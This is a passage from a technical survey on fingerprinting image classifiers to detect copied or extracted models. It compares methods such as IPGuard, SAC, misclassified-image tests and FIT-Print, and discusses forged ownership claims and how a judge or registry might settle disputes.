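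A short list of probabilities causes more trouble when the relevant class is not near the top. In tests of language models used as text classifiers, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports that two services returned only five probabilities, and that a needed class was missing in 13 to 82% of calls in a news-sorting task. Four of the five systems also gave different answers to repeated requests. If an image classifier did the same, the owner would have to send each image several times and compare averages.

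Some services return a ranked list of classes without probabilities. The ranking can still reveal a lot about which model is running, because training mainly rewards a classifier for its top answer, so the order of the other classes varies more between models. *FBI*, the preprint of Maho and colleagues' paper, reports what share of ordinary images could show with a single query whether a suspect belonged to a given family, when the suspect was one of about 1,000 known models. About 0.3% of the images could do this when the service returned only the top label, 4.8% when it returned the top three and 21% when it returned the top five.

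The advantage of seeing more labels nearly disappeared when the suspect could be an unknown variant. At a 5% false positive rate, Maho and colleagues needed 150 queries to recognise 95% of variants when the service returned only the top label, 110 when it returned the top three and 140 when it returned the top five. Their score compares where the correct class ranks in the two models' lists. Longer lists have more possible combinations of ranks, so estimating how often each occurs takes more queries.

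I-FDGSM images would also suit a service that returns only its top two classes, in order. The owner could check whether the target class comes second, which would rarely happen by chance among 999 wrong classes. Sano and colleagues have not tested this check.

### Labels alone

The probability test doesn't work on a service that returns only labels, because both copies and most independent models give an I-FDGSM image its correct label. Treating the label "cat" as a probability of 1 for cat and 0 for dog doesn't help, since the error would be 1 for all of these models.

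*Dissecting Distribution Inference*, for another purpose, estimates a hidden probability by adding random noise to an input many times and averaging the labels. If 30 of 100 noisy versions are labeled "dog", the estimate is 0.30, with a 95% margin of about 0.09 either way. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 8,000 queries per image. The estimate also measures how often noise moves the image across the boundary, which differs from the model's own output probability. It is simpler to send the same noisy images to the original and the suspect and compare the labels one by one.

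If the service hides its probabilities, the owner can still match labels on images past the decision boundary, as in IPGuard. But a label gives less information per query than probabilities do, so the owner usually needs more images, as He and colleagues found with their tampering test.

Compression can still undo a label match by moving an image back across the boundary. To guard against this, the owner can compress each candidate at several qualities and keep only those that the original mislabels the same way every time. These images probably lie farther past the boundary, where more independent models may give the same wrong label, so the owner has to recalibrate the threshold using the compressed images.

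## Are adversarial inputs better than ordinary ones?

Only some of the newer adversarial methods clearly work better than ordinary inputs. Ordinary photographs that the original misclassifies work about as well as IPGuard's images on copies that keep the original's weights, and better on extracted models. These photographs also take far less work to prepare, because the owner doesn't alter them.

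Photographs drawn at random remain a poor choice, so the owner has to select ones that separate copies from independent models.

### Asking about the original's mistakes

Godinot and colleagues call their method the Anna Karenina heuristic, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Accurate classifiers are alike in their correct answers, but each may make its own mistakes. The owner picks a random image that the original misclassifies and sends it to the suspect. If the suspect returns the same wrong label, the owner judges it a copy, and otherwise clears it.

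An exact copy always matches. For a different model, let d be the share of all images on which it disagrees with the original, and let a and a′ be the accuracies of the original and the suspect. The probability that one query exposes the difference is at least

(d − (1 − a′)) / (1 − a)

The proof takes four steps:

1. A query exposes the suspect if the two models disagree on it. The owner draws only from the original's mistakes, which make up 1 − a of all images. The probability is therefore the share of images on which the original is wrong and the models disagree, divided by 1 − a.
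2. The disagreements, d in total, consist of those where the original is wrong and those where it is right.
3. If the original is right and the models disagree, the suspect must be wrong. The suspect is wrong on only 1 − a′ of images, so these disagreements make up at most 1 − a′.
4. The disagreements on the original's mistakes therefore make up at least d − (1 − a′). Dividing by 1 − a gives the bound.

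If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of images, the bound is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 0.5. A random image would show that the suspect is a different model with a probability of only 0.15. An owner who clears the suspect at the first mismatch needs seven misclassified images to bring the chance of a false match below 1%, compared with 29 random ones. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several queries instead, but that works only if each query has a probability above one half of identifying a different model as different.

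The bound is often too pessimistic. When the two models are equally accurate, the suspect is right where the original is wrong exactly as often as the reverse. At least half of the disagreements must then fall on the original's mistakes, so the probability is at least

d / (2(1 − a))

In the example, this gives 0.75. The difference between the two bounds matters because independent models that share their training data tend to disagree about as often as they err. If two such models are 90% accurate and disagree on 10% of images, the published bound falls to zero, but the stronger one is still 0.5.

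Derived copies also disagree with the original mostly on hard images, so they lose some matches on those images too. Suppose a pruned copy disagrees with the original on 2% of images and an independent model on 10%, and half of each model's disagreements fall on the original's mistakes. On random images, the copy and the independent model would match the original at rates of 0.98 and 0.90. On the original's mistakes, the rates would be 0.90 and 0.50, which leaves much more room for a threshold.

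### The comparison at 100 queries

To find out which parts of a fingerprinting method matter, Godinot and colleagues divide each method into three steps: choosing the queries, turning the answers into a representation, and deciding whether two representations match. Their framework is called QuRD, for queries, representation and detection. IPGuard, for example, chooses adversarial images, keeps the labels unchanged, and compares the share of labels that match with a threshold. Other methods choose misclassified images, represent a model by the similarities between its answers, or train a classifier to make the decision. Godinot and colleagues recombined the parts of four existing methods into about 100 new ones.

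One of the four methods is SAC (sample correlation), which *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) proposed as an alternative to adversarial fingerprints. The table gives the share of copies that each method recognised with 100 queries and a false positive rate of at most 5%.

| Copies | Random images | IPGuard | Misclassified images | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
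| Quantised | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transferred to a related task | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Extracted using probabilities | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Extracted using labels | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Extracted using labels, with adversarial training | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on fine-tuned copies are weak evidence of the fingerprints' quality, because those copies must have been easy to identify if even random images were enough to recognise them all. The methods differ much more on extracted models, where the misclassified images beat IPGuard by a wide margin. A likely reason is that extracted models inherit many of the original's mistakes but not its exact decision boundary.

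The bottom row looks odd because adversarial training seems to make an extracted model easier to recognise. This is probably due to the choice of models. Godinot and colleagues used two public collections: ModelReuse, whose models classify dog breeds or flowers, and SACBench, whose models classify CIFAR-10 images. Both contain ordinary extracted models, but only SACBench contains adversarially trained ones.

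SACBench is the easier collection for this kind of test because its copies and independent models, unlike those in ModelReuse, form fairly distinct groups when tested on inputs the original misclassifies. Guan and colleagues built SACBench to test SAC, and Godinot and colleagues conclude that its models suit that method especially well. They also suspect that the models vary too little. The fine-tuned and transferred copies come from SACBench, so their perfect scores may not carry over to other models.

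### Comparing only right and wrong answers

Maho and colleagues also query the suspect with unaltered images, which they call benign inputs. If the suspect returns only a label, they record only whether that label is correct. For images without a known correct label, they use the majority vote of the owner's models instead.

They then measure how much the original's successes and failures reveal about the suspect's. With Y for the original's results and Z for the suspect's, the distance is

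D = 1 − I(Y; Z) / H(Y, Z)

The mutual information I(Y; Z) measures how much knowing one model's result helps predict the other's. The joint entropy H(Y, Z) measures how unpredictable the pair of results is. The distance is 0 if the results always agree and 1 if they are statistically independent.

Suppose the owner sends 100 images, and the original gets 30 right and 70 wrong. One suspect is right on 18 of the 30 and on 42 of the 70. That is 60% of each group, so the original's result doesn't help predict the suspect's, and D is 1. Another suspect is right on 27 of the 30 and wrong on 63 of the 70. Its results agree with the original's on 90% of the images, yet D is about 0.66. The threshold may therefore need to be fairly close to 1, and the owner has to find it by measuring independent models.

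The 30/70 mix is deliberate because most models get easy images right, while answers to very hard ones can change even between an original and its copy. The mix also ensures that the original's results vary, since Y cannot predict anything if it never changes. In the *FBI* preprint, the method recognised 91.7% of derived copies with this mix and 100 queries, but only 0.1% when the original got every image wrong. Godinot and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the wrong labels themselves. This also captures differences that don't count in Maho and colleagues' test, such as whether a model mistakes a cat for a dog or a fox.

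The preprint's trial covered 1,081 ImageNet models, including 35 public networks and 1,046 modified versions of them. The table shows the share of each kind that the test recognised with 100 queries at a 5% false positive rate.

| Modification | IPGuard | Unaltered images, 30/70 mix |
|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.5% | 94.1% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Weights stored in half precision | 100% | 100% |
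| Weights pruned in all layers | 72.7% | 89.5% |
| Inputs compressed as JPEG | 100% | 94.7% |
| Inputs reduced to fewer brightness levels | 9.2% | 95.4% |
| Random smoothing | 26.1% | 79.1% |

Across all modifications, IPGuard recognised 66.9% of copies, compared with 79.4% for unselected images and 91.1% for the 30/70 mix. Selecting the images on which the owner's other networks disagreed most gave the best result, 95.2%, but requires a large collection of networks.

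The comparison is probably unfair to IPGuard. Maho and colleagues replaced its search with a faster attack designed to make small changes, and they mention no equivalent of k, the minimum logit gap. Images that barely cross the boundary are fragile, as the iterative gradient-sign images were in IPGuard's own trial. This fragility could explain the 0.5% for fine-tuned copies, but not the perfect score under JPEG compression.

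The owner needs far fewer queries if they already have every model that the service might be running. They record each model's answers in advance. Before each query, a greedy algorithm picks the image that should leave the fewest remaining candidates from outside the suspected family. The service's answer rules out every model that answered differently. When this method succeeded, it took at most three queries.

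The same approach can also test whether a suspect is exactly the original. With at most two images, it distinguished the original from its known variants, except for some with a pruned last layer. By comparison, twenty of He and colleagues' sensitive samples failed to detect any half-precision copy when only small alterations were permitted. But the greedy algorithm had access to the outputs of the variants it had to exclude, which an owner facing an unknown modification doesn't have.

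### Comparing pairs of answers

SAC doesn't check whether the suspect gives the original's answer to each image. Instead, it checks whether images that receive similar answers from the original also receive similar answers from the suspect. For n images, Guan and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every two lists of output probabilities and arrange the results in a table, C, with n rows and n columns. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference between the entries of their tables:

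distance = Σ |C_suspect − C_original| / n²

Suppose the original gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for one image, and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for a second. The similarity between the two answers is 0.98. If an independent model gives the same answer for the first image but 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 for the second, the similarity between its answers is 0.38, so that entry of the table differs by 0.60.

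Reordering or renaming the classes leaves the similarities unchanged, so SAC can test copies that an operator has retrained for a different set of classes. IPGuard has no recorded label to check for in such copies, and Guan and colleagues report that it cannot test them at all. IPGuard's perfect score for transferred copies in the QuRD comparison probably comes from copies that kept their classes and only had to classify distorted images.

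Guan and colleagues offer two ways to choose the images:

- SAC-w uses photographs that are misclassified both by the original and by several models distilled from it. Fifty such images are enough, but finding them usually takes thousands of photographs.
- SAC-m pastes a patch from one photograph into another and may also flip the result. It needs only 50 to 100 photographs on CIFAR-10 and no other models to make the images, which takes about 4.5 seconds. SAC-w takes about 40 minutes, mostly to train the distilled models.

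On CIFAR-10, SAC-w and SAC-m both perfectly separated label-extracted models from independent ones, while IPGuard had an AUC of 0.81 and Lukas and colleagues' conferrable examples had 0.83. When the extracted models were also adversarially trained, the AUC fell to 0.54 for IPGuard and 0.52 for the conferrable examples, but was still 1.00 for SAC-w and 0.92 for SAC-m. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same comparison to face-recognition models.

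SAC also works with labels alone. The owner turns each label into a list that puts most of the probability on the named class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Two answers are very similar if they have the same label and dissimilar otherwise. In the CIFAR-10 trial, using only labels did not lower the AUC for most kinds of copy. But the AUC fell to 0.0 for copies whose layers had all been retrained for new classes, meaning that every independent model looked more like the original than these copies did.

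### The reply from the 2026 trial

In the AnaFP trial, Yang and colleagues included Godinot and colleagues' method, which uses misclassified images. They tested copies and independent models for four tasks. The table gives the AUCs, with a dash where a method doesn't apply to graphs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Protein graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
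| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| Universal perturbations | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |

Three adversarial methods beat the misclassified images on every task where they apply, although on CIFAR-100 universal perturbations led by only 0.004. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because Godinot and colleagues' table of results at 100 queries included none of these three methods. They did test IPGuard, and the misclassified images roughly matched or beat it in the 2026 trial too. Collecting those images for a ResNet-18 also took only 20 seconds, about a hundredth of the time AnaFP needed.

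### Why the trials rank methods differently

Some of the results conflict. IPGuard recognised all fine-tuned copies in Godinot and colleagues' comparison, but 0.5% of the fully fine-tuned ones in Maho and colleagues' trial. In Yang and colleagues' trial, its AUC for fine-tuned copies was 0.741. Several of the experimenters' choices can produce such differences.

The mix of derived copies can decide which method recognises more of them. Based on the shares in the QuRD table, IPGuard would recognise 90% of a collection with 19 pruned copies for every label-extracted one, compared with 89% for misclassified images. With equal numbers of each, misclassified images would recognise about 69% and IPGuard about 53%. The length of fine-tuning also differed between trials, with 50 epochs on ImageNet in Maho and colleagues' and 200 on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues'.

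The independent models matter just as much. Some photographs in any test set carry the wrong label, and a classifier that recognises one correctly seems to have made a mistake. Other accurate classifiers will give the same answer, so a shared answer isn't evidence of copying. Photographs that are hard to classify can also lead many models to the same wrong answer, especially if the models share training data. Guan and colleagues suggest keeping only the mistakes that independent models don't make. AnaFP uses twelve other models to choose its inputs, but the misclassified images in the 2026 trial weren't filtered this way, so part of AnaFP's lead may come from the extra information.

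Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as using misclassified training images, whereas Godinot and colleagues suggest using images like those in the owner's test set. If the 2026 trial did use training images, the baseline may have been at a disadvantage, because a network trained for 600 epochs makes few mistakes on its own training data, and a large share of those may involve wrong labels.

The papers also use different measures of success, which can favour different fingerprints. Yang and colleagues report the AUC, while Godinot and colleagues and Maho and colleagues report the share of copies recognised at a 5% false positive rate. Suppose one fingerprint ranks 60% of copies above every independent model and the other 40% below all of them. Its AUC is 0.60, and it recognises 60% of copies without a false positive. A second fingerprint ranks 20% of copies above every independent model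 and the rest above three quarters of them. Its AUC is higher, at 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80, but it recognises only 20% of copies at a 5% false positive rate. An owner who wants to avoid false accusations should prefer the first fingerprint, despite its lower AUC.

A fixed number of queries favours some methods over others. A limit of 100 puts ZestOfLIME at a disadvantage because it queries the suspect with many variants of each photograph and normally needs 1,000 to 128,000 queries. SAC, however, became less accurate when Godinot and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 400. They suspect that adding images makes all models' similarity tables more alike, including those of models that aren't copies.

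### What adversarial inputs still offer

An owner who relies on ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong can run out of them. A digit classifier with 99.7% accuracy misclassifies only 30 of 10,000 test images, and Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle an almost perfect classifier. Adversarial inputs don't run out, because the owner can start from any photograph and make new ones whenever the old ones become known.

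New inputs are especially useful if the test images are public. An operator with a stolen model can run it on the same images, find its mistakes and train it on the correct labels. That would probably remove many of the matches with little loss of accuracy. A private test set prevents this, but only until the owner sends the images to the service.

Adversarial inputs also let the owner choose which class's probability to raise. The owner could record the original's probabilities on ordinary photographs instead, since an exact copy should reproduce those too. However, if a photograph is ambiguous enough for the original to give dog a probability of 0.30, an independent model may well return 0.20 or 0.40. Sano and colleagues avoid this by raising the probability of an arbitrary wrong class. This should separate a copy from an independent model more clearly than ordinary photographs do, although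 there seems to be no published comparison.

Ordinary photographs, however, contain no delicate alteration for the service to remove, and are less likely to trigger a defence that rejects inputs close to the decision boundary. The owner can also combine the two approaches. On ModelReuse, Godinot and colleagues raised the share of copies that IPGuard recognised by about 10 percentage points by starting its search from images that the original already misclassified.

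## Can a match convince a third party?

When an owner reports that 95 of 100 images matched, other people have to trust the owner's choice of images, since some images would match on almost any model. The 2025 protocol of Sano and colleagues lets the sceptic make part of that choice. But a thief can also pass it, and perhaps someone who has never had the weights can too.

### The challenge

A sceptical third party picks an image, a wrong class and a target probability, such as a cat photograph, "dog" and 0.30. The owner returns an altered photograph. If the suspect service gives it a probability close to 0.30 for "dog", the third party accepts that the two models are identical.

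The owner never has to show anyone the original, which is the protocol's main attraction. The third party should also compare the returned image with the one they picked. Otherwise the owner could send back a picture that is half cat and half dog, and many unrelated models might give it a probability near 0.30.

A match convinces the person who set the challenge, but not necessarily anyone who reads about it later. Two dishonest people could send the service any altered photograph, see that it returns 0.283 for "dog", and then write down 0.283 as the target. A judge would therefore have to set a new challenge or trust whoever set the old one.

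### Can someone without the weights hit the target?

The protocol's first premise is that only someone with full access to the model can hit the target. Sano and colleagues assert this without testing it. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that images made with one network miss the target on another. They did not test whether a claimant could make a image that hits the target by querying the suspect service.

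Score-based black-box attacks work this way. They need a service that returns probabilities, and so does the protocol. The claimant adds a faint random pattern u to the image x, then subtracts the same pattern from it, and compares the two answers:

slope along u ≈ (p_dog(x + δu) − p_dog(x − δu)) / 2δ

where δ is a small number. If "dog" gets 0.013 with the pattern added and 0.011 with it subtracted, the pattern pushes the image towards "dog". Averaging many patterns, each multiplied by its slope, gives an estimate of the gradient that the owner would compute from the weights.

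The cost comes from the queries. An ImageNet classifier typically takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, so measuring the slope for each number separately would take about 300,000 queries per step. Random patterns need far fewer queries because a step only has to go in roughly the right direction. If 50 patterns per step and 300 steps were enough, the claimant would send 30,000 queries for one image, which would cost $3 at Amazon's 2018 price.

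Hitting an exact probability adds little difficulty. Suppose the suspect gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 on the unaltered photograph and 0.90 on an altered version the claimant has found. Blending the two in different proportions moves the probability gradually between these values, so some blend must give about 0.30. The claimant can find it by repeatedly halving the range of proportions, and ten more queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. If cat and dog share nearly all the probability, "cat" remains the top class with about 0.70.

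Such a claimant doesn't need a model, because the third party never inspects one. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar weakness in tests that compare labels. Anyone allowed to query the suspect before submitting evidence can craft inputs that work only on that suspect.

Sano and colleagues note that targeted attacks succeed less often without access to the weights. If the service rounds to two decimals, 0.013 and 0.011 both become 0.01 and the slope disappears, so the claimant has to use stronger patterns. The operator may also cap the number of queries per account, but the claimant could open several.

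A deadline would be of limited help. The third party could demand a reply within five minutes, since the owner's search takes at most 1,000 steps, probably a minute or so on a modern graphics processor. But the 100 queries within a step don't depend on one another, so the claimant can send them all at once. With a service that answers in 0.2 seconds, 300 steps would take one minute.

A limit on queries would be more effective, but only the operator can enforce it or check whether the claimant kept to it. If the claimant exceeded the limit, the operator's log would contain thousands of nearly identical cat photographs, and an innocent operator would have good reason to hand over the log.

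The third party could also ask the owner to make the image on a computer without a network connection, so that a claimant could use only models prepared in advance. An image made with a model trained on the suspect's answers would probably not hit the target, because the images transferred so badly between separately trained networks, but there seems to be no published test of this.

### Who had the model first?

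The second premise, that holding the weights shows ownership, fails because a thief who has copied the file can answer every challenge as well as the owner can. If both run a service, each can produce the same evidence that the other is using their model. Success therefore shows at most that the claimant has a model that behaves like the suspect, and Sano and colleagues go too far when they treat it as proof of ownership.

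The usual remedy is a dated record, which the owner can create without publishing the model by using a cryptographic commitment. The owner computes a short string, called a hash, from the model file and a long random number, and posts it somewhere public with a reliable date. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, and the owner cannot later find a different file that fits it. If the owner posts the hash in March and a dispute starts in October, they give the file and the random number to a judge. The judge recomputes the hash and, if it matches the posted one, knows that the owner had this file in March.

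Liu and colleagues add such a commitment to their general procedure for ownership disputes. It covers the accuser's identity, the model, the test inputs and their labels. The judge then makes four checks:

- the accuser's model gives the recorded labels on enough of the inputs;
- the suspect model does too;
- the commitment fits what the accuser has submitted;
- the commitment is older than the operator's, if the operator has one.

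The judge has to run the accuser's model to make these checks, so the accuser gives up some of the secrecy that Sano and colleagues' protocol offers.

A registration date proves that someone had the file by then, but it doesn't prove that they trained it. A thief who registers a stolen file before its owner does will have the better record. Because a registration can't be backdated, the owner should register the model before releasing it, and again after retraining it.

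An earlier date also doesn't show that the later model came from the earlier one. Two developers who fine-tuned the same public checkpoint may have matching models, and one of them will have registered first. The operator may also have a licence, or may have bought the model from someone who had one.

A record of the training would be better evidence of authorship. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can replay the training. Liu and colleagues see three problems with using it to settle ownership. It works only if the two models are identical, so a thief can defeat it with minor changes. It doesn't stop a thief who is willing to use as much computation as the developer did. And other researchers have shown that a thief can forge a valid record with less computation than the developer used.

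### Inputs made to accuse innocent operators

A dated commitment also does not stop an accuser who plans ahead. Independent models sometimes match a fingerprint by accident, and Liu and colleagues investigated whether an accuser can cause such matches on purpose.

A dishonest accuser trains a classifier and crafts test inputs that other classifiers for the same task also misclassify. They commit to both. When a competitor later launches an independent classifier, the accuser presents the inputs as a fingerprint. All the judge's checks pass, because the commitment's date is genuine and both models give the recorded labels.

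Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership, 11 watermarks and five fingerprints, and tested their attack on six. One of the six was Lukas and colleagues' conferrable examples. An honest owner makes these by favouring inputs that mislead extracted models but not independent ones, while the dishonest accuser looks for inputs that mislead both. Liu and colleagues write that IPGuard is open to the same attack, but they did not test it.

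The accuser in these trials had to make the commitment before the suspect model existed, so they could not query it and did not know its architecture. But they did have the same kind of training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail against a model trained on rare or private data, which is often the most valuable kind.

The table gives the results for conferrable examples with 100 inputs. The strict threshold is the lowest matching rate among known copies, and the moderate one is an average over copies and independent models.

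| Independent suspect | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Matching rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 57.5% | 87% | 94–99% |
| Classifiers for ten ImageNet classes | 30% | 46% | 73–94% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 28.5% | 36% | 68% |

The suspects in the top two rows differed from the accuser's model in architecture, training data or both. The attack always beat the moderate threshold for all six schemes. It failed to beat the strict threshold for one watermark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where that watermark's copies matched perfectly. It also failed for another watermark on CIFAR-10 when the suspect differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training data.

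The researchers used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image service, to detect features of faces. They made their inputs with a small network trained on CelebA, a public collection of faces, without knowing Rekognition's architecture or training data. The result is striking but somewhat easier to achieve than the others. The face task had only two labels, so any mistake the inputs caused counted as a match. The thresholds were also low, because even known copies matched as rarely as 36% of the time.

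The accuser doesn't need a very accurate model. On CIFAR-10, one with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the moderate thresholds of all the schemes, although the suspect had 86%. The attack took only a little over three hours on one graphics processor, with 18 minutes to train each of ten helper models and 14 minutes to make the inputs.

Sano and colleagues' challenge makes this attack harder, because the accuser cannot prepare the inputs before the third party has picked the image and the class. But the accuser could prepare the helper models in advance and use them to alter the chosen image. Sano and colleagues allow changes of about 13 brightness levels per pixel value, not much less than the 16 in these trials. It would be difficult to produce a probability of 0.30 on a model the accuser has never queried with an attack designed only to change labels.

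How difficult this is depends on the tolerance. Suppose the accuser can get the suspect to give the chosen class a probability of about 0.30 but cannot adjust it further, and the third party picks each target uniformly at random between 0.10 and 0.40. If the test accepts results within 10% of the target, the accuser succeeds for targets between about 0.27 and 0.33, a fifth of the range, and has about a one in ten million chance of passing ten separate challenges. If the test accepts results within 50% of the target, as it might have to when the service compresses its inputs, the accuser succeeds for two thirds of the targets and has a 1.7% chance of passing all ten.

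### How a judge can guard against false claims

The attack works because the accuser makes the inputs without supervision, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge make them instead. The owner commits only to the model and hands it over if a dispute arises. This suits fingerprints well because they don't require any change to the model. With a watermark, the judge would have to take part in every deployment, even if no dispute ever arose.

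An accuser might still be able to cheat by training their model so that inputs made from it by the proper procedure mislead other models. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for a different defence, in which the accuser supplies a cryptographic proof that they followed the procedure. Closing the loophole would require the proof to cover the training as well, which they think would take far too much computation.

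The judge could also train several independent models and try the accuser's inputs on them. If the test flags them all as copies, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser who files many claims might learn enough about these models to craft inputs that don't flag them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The defence also depends on a dated commitment, because without one the accuser can craft inputs that flag the suspect but not the judge's models.

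A third party in Sano and colleagues' protocol could use the same check by sending each altered image to a few unrelated classifiers. This would expose an image that produces 0.30 on any classifier, but not one that the claimant made by querying the suspect, so the third party would still want the claimant to make the images offline.

Finally, the operator can use adversarial training to make the model harder to mislead. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the matching rate under attack from 94% to 32.5%, which is below the moderate threshold for conferrable examples. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unfair to expect innocent developers to accept lower accuracy and longer training, and an accuser can still overcome the defence by altering the images more strongly.

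### Registering the answer in advance

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute false claims to the freedom that fingerprint tests give the accuser, since most tests accept any answers as long as the two models agree. They construct their own false claims from abnormally easy images, which all accurate models classify correctly with high confidence, so the models look alike.

They tried the attack on three methods that compare models' outputs, with mixed success. For ModelDiff, on dog breeds, the average distance between independent models and the original fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the copies' average of 0.108. For SAC, it fell only from 0.080 to 0.078, and SAC had hardly separated copies from independent models even before the attack.

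The proposed remedy is for the owner to choose a pattern of 256 bits in advance, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares, and alter a set of images until the original model's answers reproduce it. In one version, each bit comes from comparing the model's probabilities for one image before and after alteration. The bit is +1 if the cosine similarity between the two lists of probabilities is at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. The owner registers the model, the images and the pattern with a date.

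A suspect counts as a copy if it gets at most 80 of the 256 bits wrong. If an independent model's bits were like coin flips, this would happen about once in a billion times.

The method recognised all 48 copies in the trial, including extracted ones and models retrained for other tasks. It raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, while IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% of them. But those comparisons reused the same 48 models, all derived from only four originals. Each original was in effect compared with three others and their modified versions, which is far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

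Shao and colleagues also tested a dishonest accuser who optimises the images on independent models. The error rates of other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method resists false claims. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to random test images, which a dishonest accuser would not use.

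The coin-flip assumption can also fail without any dishonesty. When the service returned only labels, independent models got 37 to 40% of the bits wrong on average, depending on the version of the method, rather than the 50% that coin flips would give. There were still no false alarms, but at 37% an average independent model has 94 wrong bits instead of 128, which is much closer to the limit of 80.

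*iSeal* (2025), a scheme for language models, takes more control away from the accuser. The owner registers the model with an authority, and only a judge may manage the test prompts and send them. However, the owner has to build the identifying behaviour into the model, so the scheme cannot help with a classifier already in circulation without it.

### Registries and courts

These defences mostly assume a trusted institution that dates and stores claims. Shao and colleagues write that no such institution exists yet and that the law has no mature provisions for this kind of verification. They suggest that intellectual property offices or the AI regulators that some countries are setting up could do this. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment. A notary or a public blockchain could already date a hash, but it is unclear how much weight a court would give the date.

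There also seems to be no published court decision or technical standard on how to treat a fingerprint match. Much of the research, including the LiteGuard paper by Yang and colleagues, leaves out the judge and assumes the owner is honest, so it doesn't address the question.

For now, the most realistic use of a match is as a reason to collect more evidence, which is what Cao and colleagues had in mind for IPGuard. An owner might use it to ask a court to let a neutral expert inspect the operator's weights. If millions of weights are identical to those in a file that the owner committed to earlier, separate training is not a credible explanation. A thief can reorder neurons or rescale weights without changing the outputs, but an expert can check for that. Fine-tuning usually leaves many weights close to their old values, so a lightly modified copy should be recognisable too.

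Inspecting the weights would reveal much less about an extracted model, because its weights are new. The owner's query logs may be more useful in that case, if they show that the operator sent the many requests needed to train the copy. An innocent operator could respond with training logs, dated intermediate versions and bills for computing time, or by showing that both models came from the same public checkpoint.
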